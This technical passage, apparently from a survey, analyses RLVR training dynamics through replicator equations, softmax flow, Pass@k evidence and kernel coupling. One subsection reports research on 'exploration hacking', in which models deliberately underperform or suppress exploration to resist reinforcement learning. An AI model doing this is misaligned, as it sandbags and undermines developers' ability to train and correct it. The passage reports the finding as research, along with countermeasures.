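In the replicator equation, a type that starts at zero stays at zero. Rad and colleagues therefore conclude that RLVR can reweight the ways of reasoning a model already has but cannot reliably add new ones, a limit they call a support barrier. This barrier applies only loosely to a language model. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that softmax gives some probability to every response the generation rules allow, though often far too little to matter in practice.

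If the model gives every response a nonzero probability, the equation predicts that even a very rare correct response will soon become common. But a training run can reinforce only the responses it samples, so in practice the outcome depends on whether the correct response is sampled at all.

### How often a rare response turns up

If a response has probability p, a group of G samples contains it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. For groups of 16, this gives:

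| Probability of the response | Chance that a group contains it | Average wait, in groups | Chance of never sampling it in ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.2 | almost zero |
| 0.01 | 15% | 6.7 | 20% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63 | 85% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 625 | 98% |

A run that samples one group per prompt in each of ten passes through its data would therefore never sample a response with a probability of 0.001 for 85% of the prompts that have one.

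Until training samples a response, the reward cannot directly reinforce it. If it is the only correct response, all the answers in a group without it are wrong and get the same reward, so the group produces no update. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, stresses that such a group does not reinforce the wrong answers. But updates from other prompts still change the shared weights, and may make the correct response even rarer before training samples it.

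If the prompt also has a more common correct answer, a group without the rare one can still produce an update. In a table with one logit per response, this update doesn't change the rare answer's logit, because a missing response's logit changes by −ηp times the group's average advantage, which is zero. The rare answer's probability changes only because softmax rescales all the probabilities when the other logits change.

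Once a success appears, it makes the next one more likely, so accuracy can stay flat for a long time and then jump. The replicator equation's S-shaped curve also starts flat, so a plateau alone is not evidence against it, but the length of the plateau relative to the rise is informative. Starting from 0.01% accuracy, the replicator equation takes 4.6 units of time to reach 1% and another 9.2 to reach 99%, so the rise lasts twice as long as the plateau. Under GRPO's equation for large groups, the plateau lasts nearly five times as long as the rise, and under the plain softmax flow it lasts about 46 times as long. An abrupt rise from such a low start therefore fits those two equations, or a lucky sample after a long wait, better than it fits the replicator equation.

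### Counting the groups that succeed

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied take-off while controlling how rare the right action was. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text puzzles. A familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually removes the obstacle, but about one time in twenty only a second tool works. The best policy is to switch tools after the first one has failed twice. The frequency of this switch in the training games ranged from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000.

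The expected number of successful groups, calculated before each reinforcement learning run, predicted which of 400 runs would learn to switch. A group was successful if at least one of its attempts switched and won, and the expected number was the sum of every group's chance of success. Runs with about 10 expected successful groups had a 10% chance of learning to switch, those with 35 had an even chance, and those with 80 had a 90% chance. The threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles and this training recipe. If the threshold also held for responses with a probability of 0.001, a run would need about 2,200 groups of 16 attempts for an even chance of learning them.

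The group-size results contradict any equation based on average updates. Every batch contained 512 attempts regardless of group size, so the average update was nearly the same. Yet with 102,400 attempts per run, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, and only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Larger groups meant fewer puzzles, and a run with groups of 256 included only 400. About 20 of those required the switch, so at most about 20 groups could succeed. Showing the same 400 puzzles eight times each raised the number of runs that took off from 1 to 10 out of 10.

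Runs with the same settings could also end in opposite ways. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned the switch for none of the nine tested obstacles. It learned the switch for all nine in 53 runs, and for some but not all in only 19. A deterministic equation gives a single outcome for each starting point.

When switching was rarest to begin with, training reduced its probability by between a quarter and a half, even though switching was the better choice. Under both the replicator equation and the softmax flow, the better of two actions can only become more likely. The drop probably happened because this decision shared weights with the many others in which the familiar tool was right.

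More training overcame some of these failures. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before, almost exactly the 15.1 predicted from the count. Splitting a fixed budget into restarts from the original model led to more failures, because each restart lost the progress towards the first successes.

### Does RLVR go beyond what the base model can sample?

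Studies of larger models usually test this by measuring Pass@k at large k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. During one training run, Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 fell.

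Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores at large k. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

These results conflict with the replicator equation, though many readers take them as confirmation that selection cannot create anything new. A problem that a model fails 256 times can still have a low but nonzero success rate, and the equation predicts that training will raise it. Pass@k should therefore rise at every k. Limited sampling explains why training doesn't expand the set of problems the model can solve, but the decline in pass@k needs another cause.

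One reply to Yue and colleagues was ProRL, an Nvidia recipe that trains for much longer, with a KL penalty and regular resets of the reference policy. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, compared its second version with the base model on 3,404 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts on some of them. ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model did not, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Chance affects both numbers, because a rare success may not appear in a given sample, but chance alone would make them roughly equal. On three kinds of puzzle, however, the first version kept its advantage over the base model up to the largest k tested.

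Individual comparisons can point either way. The table adds results from Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, and from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Each cell gives the score before and after RLVR:

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | graph colouring | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (k = 2,048) | Wu and colleagues |
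| ProRL-1.5B | counting legs | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (k = 1,024) | Wu and colleagues |
| OLMo-2-1B | GSM8K | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% (k = 256) | Bangera and Gupta |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 9.2% → 12.4% | 73.6% → 55.4% (k = 256) | Cai and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 0% → 10.0% | 12.2% → 36.7% (k = 256) | Cai and colleagues |

Some claims of expansion rest on values of k too small to test it. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent trained with reinforcement learning did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. Raising the success rate on every task from 5% to 34% would produce the same result, and a response with a 5% chance is more likely than not to appear in sixteen attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished base models and found that both Pass@1 and Pass@32 rose on GSM8K.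 Base models with a higher Pass@k also generally ended with a higher Pass@k after training, as expected if training depends on sampled successes.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) showed that many published crossovers are statistically weak. Base models tend to write longer answers, so they run out of tokens more often, and graders mark unfinished answers wrong. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model left 30.6% of its answers unfinished, compared with 12.2% for its trained version. At standard limits, only one of nine public models passed Yang's test for a crossover, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for multiple comparisons.

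Yang then raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 new competition problems. Two 1.5B models, including ProRL, did fall behind their base model at a k between 11 and 63, but two 7B models did not. In a separate experiment, Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO. All four trained models fell behind the base model at about k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096.

The losses came from 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve. For example, the base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On problems like the second, the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake.

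For a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards and a fixed amount of training, the replicator equation predicts a single, higher final success rate for each starting rate. No reasonable curve of this kind fits Yang's data. Those data come from test problems, so they show that the equation can't forecast Pass@k on new problems, but they don't refute it for a prompt that the model trains on.

### Ways to bring in missing responses

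Partial credit can give training something to select when every attempt fails. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles in a programming language they had invented. The model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of its tests that it passed. This moved the model towards better programs, although fewer than 1% passed every test. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, accuracy stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. The replicator equation explains why partial credit helps, since failed programs then get different payoffs, but it doesn't explain how fully working programs became common enough to sample. For that to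 happen, an update on one program has to raise the probability of related ones. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) relies on a similar effect when it mixes easier versions of a task into training to get a model to solve one beyond the base model's ability.

Hints shorten the part of the solution that the model has to find. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Supplying the first five steps raises its success rate to 3.1%, and raises the share of groups of 16 attempts with at least one success from 1.6% to 40%. The model must still learn to solve the problem without the hint, and some failures persist even with hints. Yang gave trained models up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, and they still failed on most of the problems they had lost the ability to solve during training.

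Demonstrations from another source, a form of off-policy data, let the model learn a good response without having to sample it first. With two possible responses, where the good one has probability p, supervised fine-tuning on the good one raises its log-odds at the rate 2(1 − p), compared with 2p(1 − p) for ordinary policy gradient. The factor of p disappears because the demonstrator supplies the response. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 then takes about 4 units of time instead of 506.

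Experiments show the same advantage at large k. When Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same base model and dataset, supervised fine-tuning raised Pass@256 on Minerva from 63.2% to 66.9%, while the GRPO variant DAPO lowered it to 55.1%, although DAPO did better with one attempt. Cai and colleagues combined the approaches, using a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability before each of three rounds of GRPO. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The models solved 226 of the 538 problems they had failed in 256 attempts, and failed 38 that they had solved.

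An exploration bonus adds reward for responses that training has seldom sampled. A response that is never sampled can't receive the bonus, but its probability can still rise indirectly. In a group of varied wrong answers, the bonus makes the advantages unequal and moves the policy away from the most common mistake. If that mistake falls from 0.90 to 0.45 and the other responses keep their ratios, a correct answer at 0.001 rises to 0.0055 and appears in 8% of groups of 16.

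Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, is less dependable. If a correct answer has probability 0.001 and a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.999, doubling the temperature raises the correct answer's probability to 0.031. If the remaining probability is instead split equally among 999 wrong answers, the temperature makes no difference. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, and it still did worse than the base model at large k.

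Evolutionary game theory has equations that can revive a missing strategy, known as innovative dynamics. One of them, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) equation, is

dp_i/dt = [r_i − r̄]₊ − p_i Σ_j [r_j − r̄]₊

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The first term has no factor of p_i, so a type can grow from nothing. Suppose that B has vanished from the three-response example, leaving A at 0.70 and C at 0.30. B's reward is 0.30 above the average, so B grows at 0.30 per unit of time. A and B eventually reach 0.5 each, whatever their starting shares.

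The equation is hard to apply here because it uses the payoff of a response that the learner has not tried. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues base on it estimates payoffs from a memory of recent rewards and assigns 0 to any action missing from that memory. B would then appear below average, and its probability would stay at zero. If correct answers earned 0 and wrong ones −1, the algorithm would raise B's probability above zero, but it would do the same for every untried wrong response, and a language model has far more of those.

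### When a model avoids the rewarded behaviour

A model may also be able to produce a rewarded behaviour but avoid doing so during training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) define the term as an agent strategically altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the result. They fine-tuned models to underperform on selected tasks, and these models resisted later reinforcement learning while maintaining their performance on related tasks. They also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing exploration when they have enough information about their training.

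The replicator equation describes how selection changes probabilities, but not why a behaviour was rare at the start. Training that never samples the behaviour produces the same flat reward curve whether the model lacks the ability or is withholding it. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent. Supervised fine-tuning on examples can help distinguish the two cases because it does not depend on the model's own exploration. Jang and colleagues test it as one of their countermeasures.

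## What changes when one network's weights serve every prompt?

The softmax flow and the replicator equation, as derived so far, treat each prompt as a separate population in which only that prompt's rewards matter. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a response more likely on one prompt also changes the probabilities on others. A strategy can therefore spread on a prompt where it receives less reward than the only alternative, which neither equation allows.

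### The kernel equation

Write p_x for the list of response probabilities on prompt x, and r_x for the list of rewards. Training follows the gradient of the average reward, added up over all prompts. One small update has four stages:

- The gradient with respect to the logits of each prompt x′ is J(p_x′) r_x′, where J(p) is again the matrix diag(p) − p pᵀ.
- The weights move by the sum over prompts of D_x′ᵀ J(p_x′) r_x′. Here D_x′ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits on x′ with respect to the weights.
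- The logits on prompt x change by D_x times the movement of the weights.
- The softmax function turns this change in the logits into a change in the probabilities, multiplying it by J(p_x).

Together, these stages give

dp_x/dt = J(p_x) Σ_x′ K(x, x′) J(p_x′) r_x′, where K(x, x′) = D_x D_x′ᵀ

K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far an update on prompt x′ moves the logits on prompt x.

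When the policy is a table with a separate logit for each response to each prompt, K is the identity within each prompt and zero between prompts, so the equation reduces to the softmax flow. The natural policy gradient on the same table cancels one factor of J(p_x) and gives the replicator equation.

In a network, the natural gradient changes the weights so that the logit changes match the rewards as closely as possible, apart from a constant for each prompt. If the weights could move the logit of every response independently, the policy would follow the replicator equation on every prompt, however strong the coupling. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens, far more than any network has weights, so in general the match can only be approximate.

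Because of the kernel, the current policy and the rewards are also no longer enough to determine how the policy changes. Two networks that give every response the same probability can have different weights and therefore different kernels, in which case the same rewards will move them in different directions.

### A strategy that grows where it is penalised

Suppose that a strategy S has a single rival on each of two prompts, and that S and its rival each start at a probability of 0.5. S earns 1 more than its rival on prompt 1 and 0.5 less on prompt 2. Let K be the identity within each prompt and c times the identity between them, so that c measures the coupling. At the start, the log-odds of S on prompt 2 change at the rate

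2 × (c × 1 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.5c − 0.25

where 0.25 is p(1 − p) on each prompt. The rate is positive if c is above 0.5:

| Coupling c | Initial velocity of S on prompt 1 | Initial velocity of S on prompt 2 | Final probability of S on prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.125 | −0.063 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.094 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.075 | +0.038 | 0, after a rise to 0.65 |
| 1 | +0.063 | +0.063 | 1 |

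With c = 0.8, the probability of S on prompt 2 rises to nearly 0.65 at about t = 8 and doesn't return to 0.5 until about t = 19. It eventually falls because the signal from prompt 1 fades as the probability of S there approaches 1. The replicator equation predicts the right outcome but the wrong path, with S falling on prompt 2 from the start. With c = 1, the two prompts share a single adjustable number. S gains more on prompt 1 than it loses on prompt 2, so it takes over on both, and the replicator equation gets both the path and the outcome wrong.

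The effects of weak couplings add up across prompts. If S earned a reward of 1 on each of 100 other prompts, any coupling above 0.005 would make S grow at first on the prompt where it is penalised. Under the exact flow, the weights follow the gradient of the total reward over all prompts, so that total never falls, although the reward on a single prompt can.

### Responses that share tokens

Text also couples the responses to a single prompt, because many of them begin with the same words. Take a model with no network at all, only a table that holds a separate logit for each possible next token after each prefix. Let P(h) be the probability that a response begins with prefix h, and V(h) the average reward of the responses that do. Under ordinary policy gradient, the logit of token a after prefix h moves at the rate

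P(h) × p(a | h) × [V(ha) − V(h)]

Every response that begins with h depends on this logit, so rewarding one of them changes the others.

The three-response example, in which A and B are correct and start at 0.60 and 0.10, shows how much this matters. Suppose that two of the responses share a first token and differ in the second, while the remaining response has a first token of its own:

| Model | Velocity of A | Velocity of B | Velocity of C |
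|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | +0.180 | +0.030 | −0.210 |
| Softmax flow, one logit per response | +0.079 | −0.002 | −0.077 |
| Next-token table, A and B share a first token | +0.076 | +0.013 | −0.088 |
| Next-token table, A and C share a first token | +0.076 | +0.005 | −0.082 |
| Next-token table, B and C share a first token | +0.086 | −0.010 | −0.076 |

The probabilities and rewards are the same in every row, but B gains probability in some rows and loses it in others. If A and B share a first token, the later choice between them has no effect on the reward, so the logits for that choice never change. A stays six times as likely as B, and the policy follows the replicator path, but at a different speed. If B shares its first token with the wrong answer, it loses probability more than five times as fast as in the table with one logit per response. Whether training preserves two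 correct answers therefore depends partly on where their wording diverges.

The natural policy gradient does not have this problem. In the next-token table, it moves each logit at the rate V(ha) − V(h). When these differences are summed along a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the response's reward minus the average reward. This is the growth rate in the replicator equation for whole responses, however they are divided into tokens.

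### How updates spread in a transformer

A transformer produces its next-token logits by multiplying a vector of internal features by a final matrix W. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) uses this structure to split K into two parts. The representation part comes from changes to W and equals the inner product of the feature vectors in the two contexts. The gradient part comes from changes to the features.

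If two contexts have similar features, reinforcing a token in one also raises its logit in the other. Tomihari compared feature vectors from different samples and found an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. These figures suggest that zero coupling is a poor approximation, but they are not values of the coupling c, because K also includes the gradient part, which can have either sign.

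Tomihari also proved that if no two feature vectors have a negative inner product, the representation part of a positively rewarded update favours the sampled token over all others in every context. On this account, reinforcement learning makes a model more confident because it keeps reinforcing tokens that the model already tends to choose. This argument is incomplete, because if every response received the same positive reward, the updates from different samples would cancel in expectation. Confidence must rise for some other reason, such as the second factor of p_i in the softmax flow, likely responses tending to receive higher rewards, or sampling noise.

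The experiments show the effect clearly. Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO on general instructions, using a reward model to score the responses. The entropy of the first token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, fell throughout training. After one epoch of training on data split by reward, it averaged 1.52 for the high-reward part and 2.44 for the low-reward part. Entropy varied widely within each part, and the prompts in the two parts may have differed in entropy from the start.

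### Optimisers and a changing kernel

Most fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the diagonal matrix M holds these scaling factors, the kernel becomes D_x M D_x′ᵀ. M depends on recent gradients, so the next update depends on the history of training as well as on the current weights.

A table with one logit per response shows what the rescaling can do. Suppose that each update averages N samples and that Adam's running estimates have settled. For a fairly rare response, the average gradient on its logit is p_i A_i, where A_i is the advantage. Its typical size is about |A_i| √(p_i² + p_i/N), so the logit moves at a speed proportional to

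√(N p_i / (1 + N p_i))

For a response that appears in most batches, this speed is close to 1. The ratio between the probabilities of two common, equally good answers therefore stays nearly constant, as under the replicator equation. However, the speed no longer depends on the size of the advantage, so an answer slightly above average gains as fast as one far above it. For a response too rare to appear in most batches, the speed is proportional to √p_i, which lies between the replicator's constant rate and the softmax flow's p_i. In a network, each weight affects very many responses, so Adam's rescaling does not correct for how rare any one of them is.

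The kernel also changes as the weights move. Tomihari found that W approached its final value faster than any other part of the network. Tomihari also tried using reinforcement learning to train only W first, and then the whole network. The first stage hardly raised the reward, but the second progressed faster than standard training. Both methods began full training with similar rewards, so the faster progress is hard to explain without the change in W.

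### Prompts whose rewards barely vary

If nearly all of a model's responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the prompt contributes almost nothing to the update. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that

length of the prompt's gradient ≤ 6 L γ σ^(2/3)

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses, L is the length of the output, and γ is the largest factor by which a small change in the weights can change the logits. Cutting σ by a factor of 1,000 cuts the bound by a factor of 100. The true gradient can shrink much faster. With one good and one bad response in a table, it is proportional to σ².

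The bound holds whether the average reward is high or low, so a prompt on which the model nearly always fails gets as little signal as one on which it nearly always succeeds. The bound does not apply to the natural policy gradient, because under the replicator equation the log-odds of a good response rise at a constant rate however rare the response is. Adam does not help, because it rescales the batch's combined gradient and leaves each prompt's share unchanged. GRPO divides by the standard deviation separately for each prompt, but in the table this only changes σ² to σ.

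Training on other prompts still changes the policy's responses to a hard prompt through the kernel, and the rewards on those other prompts determine how. The replicator equation is therefore least reliable on hard prompts, where its forecast of steady progress would be most useful.

Razin and colleagues looked for the problem in seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, the rewards for many inputs were low on average and varied almost not at all between responses. Supervised fine-tuning improved the rewards for these inputs much more than reinforcement learning with Adam, which had little effect. Each estimate of σ came from only ten responses, so the sample may have missed good responses to some inputs. However, learning was still very slow in controlled experiments that ruled out insufficient exploration.

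Raising the learning rate, changing the temperature and adding an entropy bonus did not solve the problem. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning beforehand worked better. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after demonstrations for only 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after demonstrations for all of them. The other 99% of inputs had no demonstrations, so coupling between prompts is the likely reason. According to Tomihari, Razin and others (2025) later showed that accuracy alone is a poor guide to a reward model's quality, because low reward variance can make policy gradients vanish.

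### Entropy, one token at a time

A simpler approach ignores the coupling and follows one token's update at one position. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, start from the change that a policy gradient step makes to the logits after sampling token k, which is α(e_k − p). Here e_k is a list with 1 for token k and 0 elsewhere, and α is the learning rate times the advantage. Multiplying by J(p) gives the change in the probabilities, and the entropy H then changes by

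ΔH ≈ −α (S_k − Σ_i p_i S_i), where S_i = p_i (H + log p_i)

S_i is positive when p_i is above e^(−H), which is about 0.41 in the three-response example. So raising A's logit alone would lower the entropy, and raising B's alone would increase it.

To test whether the sign of S_k predicts changes in entropy, Wang, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems while updating only some tokens. In correct responses, updating only tokens with positive S_k lowered the entropy, and updating only those with negative S_k raised it. The pattern reversed in wrong responses, as predicted. Limiting the updates of tokens with extreme values raised the 7B model's average accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 16.9% with plain GRPO to 19.7%.

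These tests do not distinguish the softmax flow from the replicator equation. Under the replicator equation, the quantity corresponding to S_i is H + log p_i, which lacks the factor p_i but always has the same sign as S_i. Distinguishing the two would require measuring the size of the entropy change as well as its direction. Wang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the sharing of parameters between tokens, and argue that the agreement in their experiments shows that single-token effects dominate. The agreement supports that claim for the direction in which average entropy changes, but it provides little evidence about which tokens gain probability on a particular prompt.

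### Do nearly straight training paths support the replicator equation?

Several studies report that RLVR changes a model's weights in a simple way. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took the total change in each weight matrix and kept only its rank-1 part, the strongest pattern in that change, rescaled to the size of the full change. On average, this recovered 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance. The same reduction worked much less well for supervised fine-tuning.

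*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a straight line to each weight as a function of the training step. Across 12 reinforcement learning runs with different models, algorithms and settings, the median R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect fit. For supervised fine-tuning it was 0.43. The log-probabilities of individual tokens were about as linear as the weights. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent lowered the weights' median R² only from 0.85 to 0.81, so Adam's rescaling is not the main cause of the linearity.

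*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identified each weight block's main direction of movement during training. Progress along that direction was close to linear, with an R² above 0.98 for most blocks.

A high R² is weaker evidence than it appears. A random walk with no drift gives an R² of about 0.44 on average when regressed on time, which is close to the figure for supervised fine-tuning. If the walk has millions of coordinates, projecting it onto its own strongest direction raises the R² to about 0.96. Cai, Cao and colleagues report an average R² of 0.91, but they regressed accuracy on the direction of the update rather than the weights on time. With long vectors and few checkpoints, such a regression can fit even noise closely.

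Extrapolation is a better test, because the future of a random walk cannot be predicted from its past direction. The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark when Wei and colleagues extended the line from the first 15–20% of a 500-step GRPO run:

| Model | Before training | Extrapolated | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
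| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 87.4% | 88.5% |

The forecast was easier than the table suggests. For the 1.5B model, the extrapolated accuracy was already 67.8% at step 100 and rose by less than four points over the remaining 400 steps. Wei and colleagues conclude that nonlinear models add no further gain, although a neural network predictor reached 72.1% at step 500, slightly better than linear extrapolation.

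Extrapolating weights along a straight line also has limits. When Wang, Liu and colleagues extended the line through the starting weights and those at step 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at the weights predicted for about step 900 and then declined. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, fitted lines to the rank-1 parts of the updates at ten checkpoints and predicted the next five. For more than half of the parameters, the prediction was worse than a constant equal to the average of the true values. The two findings are compatible because noise can exceed the drift over five checkpoints even if the drift over a whole run is nearly straight.

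Straight paths are only weak evidence for the replicator equation. Log-ratios do change linearly under it when rewards are fixed, but many other rules produce nearly straight paths too. For example, with one right and one wrong response, the log-odds under the softmax flow curve noticeably as accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, yet a straight line fits them with an R² of 0.98.

A network whose kernel hardly changes can also have weights that move in a nearly straight line for reasons unrelated to the replicator equation. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that, near the starting weights, GRPO's gradient stays close to √(a/(1 − a)) v, where a is the accuracy and v is a fixed vector, the average gradient of the log-probability over the initially correct responses. The theorem applies only to early training. If it held at high accuracy, the updates would grow without limit as a approached 1, but the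 actual gradient shrinks as errors disappear.

They attribute the straightness mainly to noisy rewards, which they argue average out all but the most frequent patterns. In their main comparison, adding noise to supervised fine-tuning raised its median R² from 0.43 to at most 0.58, still well below the RLVR runs, so noise explains only part of the difference.

The slopes of the log-ratios would be a stronger test of the replicator equation than their linearity. Under the replicator equation with right-or-wrong rewards, the log-ratio of a correct response to a wrong one rises at the same rate on every prompt, and the log-ratio of two correct responses stays constant. Moving the weights in a fixed direction v also makes the log-ratios linear, but their slopes depend on the network's derivatives D_x and can differ for every pair of responses.

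The token measurements are evidence against a separate replicator equation for each prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured log-probabilities on solutions to AIME 2024 problems, which they used as a test set. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely in these solutions during training, while the probabilities of tokens in routine calculations hardly changed. The model received no rewards on these problems, so a separate replicator equation for each would predict no change.

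## What happens when the reward changes during training?

Developers often change the reward while a model trains, for example by fixing a broken grader, retraining a reward model on new samples, or training the model against a copy of itself. The replicator equation handles changing payoffs exactly, but an accurate prediction requires an accurate forecast of those payoffs.

### Accumulated payoffs

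When payoffs vary with time, the average r̄ still cancels from the difference between two per-head growth rates. Integrating that difference gives

p_i(t) = p_i(0) exp(R_i(t)) / Σ_j p_j(0) exp(R_j(t)), where R_i(t) = ∫₀ᵗ r_i(s) ds

Under the replicator equation, rewards affect the final policy only through each response's total payoff R_i, so training on two rewards in either order should give the same result. Under the softmax flow, the order generally does affect the result when there are three or more responses. Swapping two phases of training would therefore be a simple test of the replicator equation.

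Past payoffs also delay the policy's response to a change in reward. Suppose that in the three-response example the answer key is inverted for the first 2 units of time, so that only the wrong answer C earns a reward. C's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.76. After the developers correct the key, the policy takes another 2 units to return to where it started.

The softmax flow also takes exactly as long to recover as it took to go wrong. The replicator velocity J(p)r and the softmax velocity J(p)²r are both proportional to the rewards, so reversing the sign of every reward reverses the velocity at every policy, and the run retraces its path. Swapping right and wrong in an answer key has the same effect, because adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change either velocity. Exact gradient flow on a network's weights also retraces its path when the rewards are reversed.

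With two responses, the log-odds under the softmax flow depend only on the accumulated difference in payoff, however the rewards change. The softmax flow and the replicator equation therefore return to the starting policy at the same time. Softmax policy gradient can recover more slowly than the replicator equation predicts only if there are at least three responses and the change in rewards isn't a pure sign reversal.

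### Matching pennies with a switch

*Neural Replicator Dynamics*, by Daniel Hennes, Dustin Morrill and colleagues, gives an example in which the reward changes during training. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The learner wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The opponent's choices are fixed in advance, with heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Over T rounds, always playing heads earns −0.2T and always playing tails earns 0.2T. The learner's regret is the better of these two totals minus its own total. The learner sees the payoff of every action in every round, so there is no sampling noise.

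Hedge, the exponential weights algorithm, had nearly constant regret. The regret of softmax policy gradient grew roughly as √T, even with the best step size for each T. Hennes and colleagues then added a useless third action, which forfeits the round and always gives a loss of 1. Hedge's regret stayed constant, but the regret of softmax policy gradient grew in proportion to T.

| Payoff to the learner | Heads | Tails | Forfeit |
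|---|---|---|---|
| First 40% of rounds | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Last 60% of rounds | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| What an exact sign reversal would give | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The forfeit action matters because its payoff doesn't change sign. Let q be the learner's probability of playing tails. In a small-step approximation for a long game, 1/q grows at a rate of about 6 per unit of time during the first phase. After the switch it falls at a rate of only about 4, so undoing the first 40% of the game takes about all of the remaining 60%. The learner plays heads almost to the end and earns about −0.2T, for a regret of about 0.4T. Without the forfeit action, both rates are about 4, and the learner is back at even odds after 80% of the rounds.

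Forfeiting even becomes more likely after the switch. As the logit for heads falls, the softmax function redistributes the lost probability to both other actions, and the log-probability of forfeiting rises about half as fast as that of tails.

Under the replicator equation, the log-ratio of heads to tails rises at a rate of 2 for the first 40% of the game and falls at the same rate afterwards. It reaches zero after 80% of the rounds, with or without the forfeit action, and tails is more likely than heads from then on. The learner therefore loses its gains from the first 40% of the rounds over the next 40%, then earns about 0.2T in the rest.

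### The one-line change

To get this behaviour from a neural network, Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD) changes one line of the policy gradient algorithm. If A_a is the advantage of action a, π_a its probability and z_a its logit, the two updates are

softmax policy gradient: Δθ = η Σ_a A_a ∇_θ π_a

NeuRD: Δθ = η Σ_a A_a ∇_θ z_a

The change removes the second factor of probability from the softmax flow. Both sums run over every action, so the algorithm must estimate each action's value, which it does with a second network. This is practical in a card game with a few legal moves, but a language model has too many possible responses and would need the noisier, sampled version of exponential weights.

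NeuRD's logits can also grow without limit, so the algorithm blocks any update that would push a logit past a chosen threshold. Once a logit reaches the threshold, the policy no longer reflects the full accumulated payoff, and the formula above stops being exact.

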